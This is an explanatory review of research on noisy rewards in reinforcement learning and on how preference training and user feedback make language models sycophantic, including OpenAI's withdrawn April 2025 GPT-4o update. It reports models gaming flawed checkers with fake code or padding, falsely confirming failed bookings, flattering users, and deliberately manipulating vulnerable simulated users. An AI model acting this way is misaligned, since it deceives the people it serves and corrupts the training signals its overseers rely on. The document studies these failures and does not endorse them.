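Automatic checks make mistakes too. A maths checker may reject "1/2" because its answer key has "0.5", and software tests may miss a bug. The usual training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the policy write several responses to each prompt, then makes those with above-average reward more likely and the rest less likely. What matters is how much more often right answers pass than wrong ones:

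J = pass rate of right answers − pass rate of wrong answers.

If the check reverses a share e of verdicts at random, J equals 1 − 2e, the same factor that shrinks a rater's preferences.

Learning stalls when a check passes wrong answers as often as right ones, because the reward no longer distinguishes between them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Rate or Fate?* for an idealised version of GRPO. Their result depends on J, the rate at which right answers pass minus the rate at which wrong ones do. When J is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero, so random error slows learning without changing its outcome. When J is zero, the share doesn't change on average, and when J is negative, wrong answers take over. A check that passes 70% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5, and they estimate that training with it takes about twice as long as with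 a perfect check. In their experiments on Python programming, learning changed direction at a J of zero, as predicted.

Real training has a limited budget, so slower learning can still produce a worse model. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that at a J of 0.3 the models in these experiments scored 16.0 when most errors were right answers marked wrong and 14.6 when most were wrong answers marked right, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. In another experiment they review, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a maths benchmark by only about 4 points, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

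Small amounts of noise often do little harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems and sometimes reversed every test result for all the responses to a problem. The average score stayed within 1 point of the result without noise (89 out of 100) at noise rates up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, then dropped substantially at 40%. These estimates are considerably uncertain, and the true loss at 20% could be nearly 3 points.

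This kind of noise also does unusually little harm. Reversing a whole group exactly reverses the update, so updates still point in the right direction on average. When Plesner and colleagues reversed individual responses instead, a rate of only 10% lowered performance by 3 to 4 points, although they ran that test just twice. They also drew new noise each time a problem came up, so no problem's check was permanently faulty.

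A wrong answer key causes the same error every time its question is used in training. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a maths model on keys made up entirely of plausible wrong answers generated by a model. It scored 8 to 10 points lower than when trained on correct keys. On a question with such a key, the right answer always fails and a plausible wrong one always passes, so J is negative for that question even if it is positive across the dataset. With half the keys wrong, several improved algorithms, including one that corrects for random noise, did no better than plain GRPO.

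In the same study, Zhu and Kang also looked at errors that people made. They checked 600 examples from a popular dataset for turning questions into database queries and found mistakes in 62%. Across five models, training on the originals gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected versions.

Feedback errors do the most damage when a model can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums with decimals and built flaws into the checker. Random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. But when the checker passed any response containing the word "python", the model learned to write imitation code with invented output, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When the checker rewarded the word "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly sound working,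 and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

The outcome depended mainly on how often the model already produced the trigger and whether responses containing it tended to be right or wrong. The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In one test, the checker accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one, and progress stalled. When it accepted near misses on only one side, it made fewer errors at the start but the result was worse, apparently because this pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

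Even a very high error rate can be harmless if the errors only withhold reward. Egashira and colleagues built a checker that failed every answer in English. One model, Qwen, switched to Chinese and then learned the sums. Another, OLMo, learned to pad its responses with repeated English words, which confused the language detector. Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion from the studies they reviewed: whether a policy can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. They cite a theoretical result from 2017 that a few corrupted states can be enough for nearly the worst possible outcome. A rater's preference for agreement is the kind of error a policy can find and reproduce, since the policy can always produce agreement.

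### The dispute over random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, by 21.4 points. This is surprising because J is zero for a random reward, so a model should learn nothing from it. Correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data cutoff, correct rewards had a clear advantage and the gains from the other rewards were small.

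Shao and colleagues now attribute the effect to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how much an update can raise a token's probability, in proportion to its current value. At a cap of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random updates may therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code that it never runs, and random rewards raised how often it did this from 65% to over 90%.

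That habit can explain only part of the gain. Before training, the model was right 60.9% of the time with such code and 28.0% of the time without it. If those two rates stayed fixed, using code 90% of the time instead of 65% would raise accuracy by about 8 points, and using it every time would raise accuracy by less than 12.

Other researchers suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a benchmark free of such leaks, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object more simply that gains from reinforcement learning should at least exceed what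 a better prompt achieves without training.

Shao and colleagues also reported a gain of 24.1 points from training on deliberately wrong answer keys. Zhu and Kang rechecked the keys and found that about 16% were right. With those removed, training on the rest did no better than rewarding any answer in the proper format.

However, leaked answers cannot fully explain the gains from coin-toss rewards, because Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found gains from random rewards in other model families too. They also calculated that the bias from clipping is too weak to teach a model anything useful. They suggest that stronger models suffer less from random rewards because they write fewer wrong answers for a coin toss to reinforce.

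Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested that explanation with newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. They trained two versions of OLMo-2, saved at different points in its original training, on the same responses with the same random rewards. When the responses came from the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. Since the responses were identical, the difference must lie in the models themselves. The best of sixteen runs took the later version from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain is a fairer measure of what random rewards do.

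The cause remains unsettled, but under all of these explanations, random rewards at most bring out an ability the model already had, rather than teaching it which answers are right. A rising benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that noisy feedback was good enough, unless the same model fails to improve when its rewards are random.

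## How does a slight preference for agreement make a model sycophantic?

Raters who lean slightly towards agreement can produce a model that agrees most of the time, because training multiplies the odds of whatever the reward favours. Suppose users state a mistaken belief, and the starting model agrees in 30% of its responses and corrects them in the rest. Raters shown one response of each kind pick the agreeing one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreeing response's reward is higher by log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41 points.

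In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia work out what optimisation does with such a lead. They start from the exact solution to the RLHF problem. With k, for optimisation pressure, in place of 1/β, it is

trained probability = starting probability × exp(k × reward) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(k × reward) over the starting model's responses. If every agreeing response scores 0.41 points more than every correction, each unit of pressure multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.41), which is 1.5. The odds start at 30 to 70, or 0.43, and rise to 0.64 at a pressure of 1, 0.96 at 2 and 3.25 at 5.

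The table gives the resulting share of responses that agree with the user. The second column shows this example. In the third column, raters pick the agreeing response only 56% of the time, which is about the effect that Sharma and colleagues estimated for the strongest single feature in Anthropic's data. In the fourth column, the preference is 60% again, but the model starts out agreeing only 1% of the time.

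| Pressure k | 60% preference, 30% at start | 56% preference, 30% at start | 60% preference, 1% at start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 1% |
| 1 | 39% | 35% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 49% | 41% | 2% |
| 5 | 76% | 59% | 7% |
| 10 | 96% | 83% | 37% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that optimisation has little to amplify when a model is confident of the facts. In this idealised setting, though, enough optimisation eventually overcomes that advantage too.

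### How the reward comes to favour agreement

Real responses vary in reward even when they all agree with the user. To allow for this, let A be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. Shapira and colleagues prove that

change in the share that agrees = Cov(A, exp(k × reward)) / Z,

with the covariance taken over the starting model's responses. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Sycophancy therefore rises if agreeing responses have a higher average value of exp(k × reward) than corrections do, and falls if they have a lower one.

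Under weak pressure, exp(k × reward) is close to 1 + k × reward, and the result simplifies to

change ≈ k × p(1 − p) × (average reward of agreeing responses − average reward of corrections),

where p is the share that agreed at the start. With the numbers above and a pressure of 0.1, the change is 0.1 × 0.21 × 0.41, which takes the model from 30% to just under 31%. The direction depends only on which kind of response earns more on average.

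That gap in average reward comes from mixed pairs, in which raters compare an agreeing response with a correction. When raters compare two agreeing responses, or two corrections, they show which is better written or argued, but not how much they value agreement. Shapira and colleagues measure raters' bias as the average log-odds that they pick the agreeing response in mixed pairs. They prove that this average equals the reward gap when data is unlimited and raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model.

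Balancing a dataset politically would not remove such a bias. Raters might favour praise of nuclear power when the user supports it and criticism when the user opposes it. With equal numbers of prompts from supporters and opponents, the reward model would learn no position on nuclear power but would still learn to reward agreement.

### When a majority or an average misleads

The measure averages log-odds rather than votes, so the gap can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses each beat a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of mixed comparisons. But the ordinary agreeing responses score 0.41 points above a correction and the absurd ones score 4.60 below. The average gap is therefore −0.09, and weak optimisation would make this model slightly less sycophantic.

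The improvement would not last. In this example, once the pressure passes about 0.1, the model agrees more than it did at the start, because training has removed the absurd responses and kept the agreeing ones that raters like.

A few very high-reward responses can also reverse the direction of the effect as pressure grows, because exp(k × reward) gives the top scores increasing weight. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 1% are unusually persuasive and score 3. Corrections score far higher on average, and at a pressure of 1 agreement falls from 30% to 16%. But it rises to 23% at a pressure of 2 and 64% at a pressure of 3. A developer who tested only the lightly trained model would conclude that the reward discouraged sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues give the opposite example, in which rare, highly rewarded corrections eventually displace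 agreement, so stronger optimisation can also reduce sycophancy.

Best-of-N sampling behaves similarly, except that only the ranking of responses matters. The change in agreement is N × Cov(A, U^(N − 1)), where A measures a response's agreement with the user and U is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than it does. At N = 16, selection makes a response at the 95th percentile about seven times as common and a median response about 2,000 times rarer. The change in agreement therefore depends mainly on how many of the highest-scoring responses agree with the user.

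When raters' choices do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model can favour correction even though raters favour agreement on average. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four responses in which preferences run in a circle: raters prefer an agreeing response to one correction, that correction to another, and the second correction to the agreeing response. The average log-odds on mixed pairs (one agreeing response and one correction) favour agreement by 0.32, but the fitted reward slightly favours correction. They also prove that this cannot happen if the raters' bias is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs. For example, if raters prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time on every mixed pair, and no true or predicted preference on those pairs is more lopsided than 80 to 20, an average error below about 6 percentage points rules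 it out.

### Do real reward models favour agreement?

The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured correction on most prompts, but favoured agreement on about 30% to 40%. The researchers took factual questions from a test set by Sharma and colleagues and added a mistaken user in two ways. In one, the user tentatively suggests a wrong answer, for example that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In the other, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128. They favoured agreement on slightly more prompts when the user challenged an answer than when the user suggested one, and the largest model favoured agreement about as often as the smallest.

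The researchers also tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They sorted the prompts by whether agreement or correction had earned more, and had a separate model answer them without any instruction to agree or correct. Then they used the reward model to pick the best of N responses. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had earned more and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This shows that a gap measured on staged responses carries over to ordinary ones, though the test is not fully independent because the same reward model did the sorting and the selecting. The separate model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

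The gaps may partly reflect style. Instructions to support the user probably made the responses warmer or more assured as well as more agreeable, and the experiment did not control for tone or length. It also used reward models that were already trained, so it can't show that raters' preferences caused the gaps. The best evidence for that link is still the correlation that Sharma and colleagues found in Anthropic's comparisons.

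Raters might favour agreement because they like a response that is kind to the user, or because they share the user's misconception and pick the response that matches their own belief. The second possibility is the concern behind Lambert's question about people who rate answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the raters wrote the prompts themselves than when someone else does the rating. This appears to be untested, but developers could test it fairly easily by having the prompts' writers and a group of strangers rate the same pairs of responses.

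### Optimising against Claude 2's reward model

Optimising against a commercial reward model has had mixed effects. Sharma and colleagues worked with the one Anthropic used to train Claude 2, after first measuring sycophancy in five assistants of 2023 from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five were sycophantic in several ways:

- They gave more positive feedback on an argument, poem or mathematical solution when users said they liked it or had written it.
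- They backed down when challenged. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- They moved towards users' guesses. A wrong suggestion, even one made with little confidence, lowered accuracy by up to 27% (for Llama 2).
- They repeated users' errors. Asked to analyse a famous poem that the user had credited to the wrong poet, they often went along with the mistake, although they could name the right poet when asked.

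These systems are long out of date, so the figures are weak evidence about current assistants, but the optimisation experiment is still relevant to the theory. Sharma and colleagues had a version of Claude 1.3 write up to 32 responses to each prompt and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. As the number of responses grew, the model moved less towards users' guesses and repeated fewer misattributions. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model gave more biased feedback and repeated more misattributions.

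Misattribution therefore fell under one method and rose under the other, even with the same reward model. This is consistent with the theory, because the covariance depends on the starting model's responses as well as on the reward. Reinforcement learning on one set of prompts also changes how the model responds to others, while best-of-N sampling selects a response to each prompt separately, and the theory doesn't account for this difference.

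Even where selection reduced sycophancy, a better reward would have reduced it further. The researchers made a second version of the reward model by adding a request for truthful answers to each conversation before scoring it. Selecting with this version consistently gave less sycophantic responses. The researchers also used their list of misconceptions again, choosing among 4,096 responses from a model told to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the response chosen by Claude 2's reward model was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth would have reduced this to about 25%.

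### Sycophancy before preference training

Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, so raters' preferences at that stage cannot be the whole cause. Imitation is an obvious candidate. Pretraining on human text or instruction tuning on example answers could teach a model to go along with whoever is speaking.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested when sycophancy appears in three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The table averages the results over the three models.

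| Sycophancy score | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a right answer under pressure | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agreeing with the user's opinions | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Validating users and avoiding direct advice or challenge | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons (three models on three tests), by an average of 4.2 points in those four. Instruction tuning caused the large jump on the third test. One of the biggest later increases, 11.7 points in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, came in a stage after preference training that rewarded answers an automatic check could verify.

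These results are evidence against preference training being the main cause, at least in small models, but they don't rule out a role for human preferences. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, much of the instruction data was written by larger models that had themselves been through preference training. If one company's raters favor agreement, that preference could reach another company's model through this data, though their study can't show whether it did.

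Earlier studies had reached different conclusions about whether pretraining alone produces sycophancy. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models were sycophantic and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated part of their test on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or no sycophancy.

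Researchers usually measure sycophancy by counting changed answers, but that count also depends on how confident the model already was. If a model's right answer leads a wrong one by 2 points in log-odds, a user's suggestion worth 3 points in favor of the wrong one will change the model's answer. If later training raises the lead to 10 points, the same suggestion changes nothing, although the model gives it just as much weight. Yao and colleagues measured the lead and the effect of the suggestion separately in 13 versions of open models and found that training after pretraining increased the typical lead by a factor of 2 to 20. A model can therefore look less sycophantic only because it has become more confident in all its answers, including the wrong ones.

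After separating that out, they found two behaviours with different origins. The first is giving weight to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Every pretrained model already did this, and gave a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable stranger's, as one would expect from imitating text in which such claims are often right. But just mentioning that B was one of the options had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement, so some of the effect doesn't depend on anyone claiming that B is right.

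The second behaviour is giving up an answer when the user objects. The pretrained models mostly kept their answers when the user gave no reason for objecting, but every later version gave up its answers more often than the pretrained model it came from. The released models gave up more than half of their right answers on the questions they were least sure of. This behaviour had appeared by the end of instruction tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

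*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), a much larger study, only partly supports this finding. It followed 30 open models through 741 saved versions. Huang and Cai gave each version a short moral story and a verdict it had supposedly reached, then had the user object. Most of the models began both following the user's opinion and abandoning the verdict before instruction tuning. In OLMo 3, the tendency to give way more than doubled within 2,000 training steps, when developers added instruction-style material to the last part of pretraining. Later training changed this tendency by a median of 11 percentage points, raising it in some models and lowering it in others.

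The two studies' results may differ because Huang and Cai supplied the model's first verdict. A model may more readily abandon a verdict it would never have given. The supplied verdict was also sometimes wrong, so giving way in their test was not always sycophantic.

Huang and Cai also found that pretraining often determines roughly how much a model gives way to users, while later training largely determines on which questions it does so. For models with both instruction tuning and preference training, the version saved after preference training predicted most of the final pattern across questions, and the pretrained version predicted very little of it. Preference training can therefore change which users get a sycophantic answer without changing the average score.

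### Sycophancy from preference data that does not favour agreement

Preference training can also increase sycophancy even when the chosen responses agree with users no more often than the rejected ones. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, whose developers used direct preference optimisation. Across 11 kinds of user objection, the model gave up 12% of its correct answers before preference training and 32% after it.

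Human raters had little to do with this. For half of the data, the developers had a large model, Qwen3-32B, write every chosen response and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, write every rejected response, assuming the large model's would be better. But Qwen3-32B gives way to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on this half alone, it gave up 35% of its right answers. When they swapped the labels, so that the tiny model's responses were the chosen ones, it gave up only 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of response-writing models, the ratio between the two models' sycophancy explained 76% of the variation in the result.

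They tested the explanation in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* directly by having another model rate how far each response endorsed the user's view. About 6% of chosen responses and 6% of rejected ones endorsed it. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. By that measure, the dataset discourages sycophancy, but the model still became more sycophantic.

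The covariance formula is consistent with this result, because it holds for any reward, including the one that direct preference optimisation learns implicitly. But that reward can't be reliably inferred from the visible agreement in the data. The theory treats each prompt separately and assumes unlimited data, whereas a real model generalises from one kind of prompt to another. Only 4% of the OLMo 3 examples had more than one turn, and the researchers found none in which a model gave in to a mistaken objection. The student model seems to have learned to resemble Qwen3-32B more than Qwen3-0.6B in general, including in its tendency to give in. Removing the 60,000 examples that looked most responsible did not reduce the effect.

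Developers who screen their data for flattering or spineless answers could therefore miss the problem. But the finding concerns data that models wrote and labelled, so it doesn't show how much human raters contribute to sycophancy when they do prefer agreement.

Yang and colleagues also tested OLMo 3 and found that preference training raised the rate at which it gave up right answers by only 3.3 percentage points, to about 64%. They used mathematical and medical questions and up to four rounds of increasingly forceful argument, some with citations. Under that much pressure, OLMo 3 already gave way about 60% of the time before preference training, so a milder test may show the change better. Either way, estimates of how much one training stage contributes depend on how hard the simulated user pushes.

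### Model size and different kinds of sycophancy

Larger models are more sycophantic in some studies and less so in others. Blank and colleagues found that larger models often gave way more readily to objections. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) tested 56 open models, from 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, on questions whose prompts endorsed a wrong answer. Larger models favoured the truth more strongly, whether pretrained or instruction-tuned. Larger instruction-tuned models were also less sensitive to pressure, but larger pretrained models were slightly more sensitive. As a result, the training that follows pretraining sometimes made small models easier to mislead but usually made large ones harder to mislead.

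The kind of pressure also mattered a great deal. An expert's endorsement of the wrong answer changed 55% of right answers, while a user's belief in it changed 17% when the user was very unsure and 47% when very sure. Saying that the user was a professor, without endorsing any answer, changed fewer than 1%. The models were evidently responding to the claim and the authority behind it, not to status alone. These suggestions were part of the prompt, whereas the objections in Blank and colleagues' test came after the model had answered, so the two findings on size do not really conflict.

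Models' internal activity also suggests that sycophancy is several behaviours. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* compared a model's internal activity when it agreed with a false claim, agreed with a true one, or praised the user. The paper identified a direction in that activity for each behaviour, then strengthened or weakened one direction at a time. In Qwen3-30B, adjusting the direction for false agreement changed how often the model agreed with false claims by about 17 percentage points on average, but changed true agreement and praise by only about 1 point. The directions for true and false agreement were almost identical in the early layers and separated in later ones, so the model represented a difference between the two that its words alone would not reveal.

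Most of this evidence comes from simple arithmetic and factual statements, and the researchers inserted the praise themselves. The separation was weaker on harder questions that people often get wrong. Still, if flattery and agreement with false claims are separate inside the model, a reward can increase one without the other. That may partly explain why training made Claude 2's feedback more biased, while selecting its answers with the same reward model made them less biased.

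## What happens when users' own reactions become the reward?

Chatbot companies can also train on the reactions of their own users, who have more reason than hired raters to reward agreement. A rater usually compares two answers to a stranger's question, follows written instructions, and has no personal stake in the result. A user reacts to an answer in their own conversation, usually at once and without instructions, and often hopes for a particular reply. The shop owner in the sales example would be rating an assessment of their own theory, and perhaps of their decision to raise prices.

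Users know some things that raters don't, such as what they meant by a question and whether the suggested code ran. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons companies want user feedback. It costs nothing to collect, satisfied users use the product more, and a model could learn to suit each person.

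That last attraction is also a danger. A model normally has no information about its rater, so it can learn only the tricks that work on raters in general. But a conversation can reveal a great deal about a user, including what they like to hear. Raters who write their own prompts, as some of Anthropic's did, can also reveal some of this.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI added users' reactions to the rewards for GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. It withdrew the new version within days and described what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the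 model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes such as the use of memory from earlier conversations and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

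Changes that are harmless separately can have this effect when a developer combines them. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction half a point above an agreeing answer, while users' clicks score the agreeing answer one point higher. If clicks have 20% of the weight, the correction leads by (0.8 × 0.5) − (0.2 × 1), or 0.2 points. One change raises the weight of clicks to 30%, and the correction still leads by 0.05. A second change of the same size raises the weight to 40%, and the agreeing answer now leads by 0.1. Strong optimisation can turn that gap into a large change in behaviour. These numbers are invented because OpenAI's account does not include the actual weights.

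The update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users. The users who tried the update seemed to like it, but the tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. If users tend to click in favour of agreeable answers, a test that counts clicks will score such answers higher too, so the A/B tests offered little independent evidence about the new reward.

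The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had used the model at length and said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive figures and launched the update because users in the trial had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision and said that it would let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B test results were good.

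It is still unclear how much the thumbs signal contributed. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), published a few days before the fuller account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller account calls its diagnosis an "early assessment" and says several changes may each have contributed. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have isolated its effect. The case is therefore stronger evidence that user approval can hide sycophancy during testing than that it caused the sycophancy in training.

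### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues isolated the effect of user feedback by training on nothing else. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its responses, since repeatedly releasing models trained this way to real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical. After each round, the researchers used the conversations with especially good or bad ratings to make the well-rated kind of response more likely and the badly rated kind less likely.

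| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for a harmful habit | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Not hearing about an error | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The experience of having tried it | Leave out the risks |
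| Political questions | Agreement with their views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model had behaved well in most of these settings beforehand, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour. In the booking setting, users could not see the failed attempt, so a false confirmation earned a better rating than the truth. These confirmations are deceptive whether or not the model intended to mislead.

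Williams and colleagues designed the users to reward bad behaviour, so the results cannot show how often real users do so. They acknowledge that the third setting was unrealistic, because taking a harmful step reliably gave the user a good experience. They tested whether ordinary training would find such rewards when they conflicted with the model's earlier safety training.

Most people would probably not rate a chatbot highly for encouraging an addiction. To allow for this, Williams and colleagues made only some users easy to influence in the first setting. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too heavily on the chatbot, while other users seemed independent and gave sensible ratings. Even when only 2% of users were easy to influence, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.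 It could also learn to target them when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

In the earlier example about college grants, the majority's preference won because the reward model could not tell students apart. A chatbot that can tell its users apart can give each group the advice it likes. Suppose cautious advice pleases 98% of users and encouragement pleases the other 2%. Tailoring the advice to each group raises average approval by only two percentage points over giving everyone cautious advice, but training can still teach the chatbot to do this. A developer who checked average behaviour across all users would find harmful advice in at most one conversation in fifty.

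The standard tests missed much of the bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and training on user feedback often didn't change the scores, even when every user rewarded bad behaviour. When only 2% of users did, the scores were no different from the original model's.

They also tried two kinds of safeguard. One was mixing established safety data into the training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the first setting, even when safety data made up as much as three quarters of the total. But it did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer could easily have concluded that it had worked.

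The other safeguard was an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, which removed conversations it flagged as harmful before the model could learn from them. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the judge worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the judge stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the first and last settings, the judge removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

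Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it answered. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often wrote a plan to manipulate the user for the user's own benefit. This could be evidence of intent, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Williams and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to rationalise whatever training rewarded.

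### What real people think of a sycophantic adviser

Real people also gave higher ratings to an AI that took their side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 AI models approved of what users had done or planned to do, then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States.

The paper's most quoted finding is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% is a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. The preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts for about 3,000 requests for personal advice. Among responses that took a clear position, people affirmed the user 39% of the time, while the models did so 77% to 94% of the time, with an average of 87%. The gap on these questions is therefore 48 points,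 and the models affirmed users about 2.2 times as often as people did. A 49% relative increase would have brought the models only to 58%.

These rates leave out most of the responses. Annotators could not reliably tell neutral answers from those that supported the user only by implication, so the researchers excluded both groups, which made up 68% of people's responses and between 57% and 86% of each model's. Across all responses, the models explicitly affirmed the user about 25% of the time and people 12%. The difference is larger for explicitly declining to approve, which people did in 19% of responses and the models in about 3%. The human answers came from professional advice columnists and the highest-voted replies on Reddit, and may be blunter than what a friend would say.

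Approval is not always sycophantic, so the researchers also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the poster described a conflict and the community judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. On a separate set of statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature, the models approved 47% of the time on average, ranging from 22% for a Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek's model.

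The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, but their version of GPT-4o predated the withdrawn update. It still affirmed users in 91% of its clear responses to requests for advice, so the version OpenAI restored may also have been sycophantic. Newer models may be no better. Vladimir Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more") describes how Stanford researchers tracked known weaknesses of language models over the years. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but the tendency to agree with users was one of three that had grown worse.

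In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged the central character to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either defended or criticised that character. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

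Participants whom the AI had supported felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 1.0 to 2.0 points on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 0.5 to 1.4 points. Both effects were smallest in the live conversations. When participants with imagined conflicts wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support. Neither a warmer style nor telling participants that a human had written the reply significantly changed these judgements.

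Most importantly for training, participants preferred the AI that supported them. They rated its responses 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted it more, and said they were more likely to use it again. In the live conversations, their ratings of the supportive AI were 13% higher for likelihood of using it again and 0.46 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale. The published margin of error implies that individual quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, a random rating of the supportive AI would be higher than a random rating of the critical one about 59% of the time. In the earlier example of amplification, a 60% preference was enough to make a model agree most of the time.

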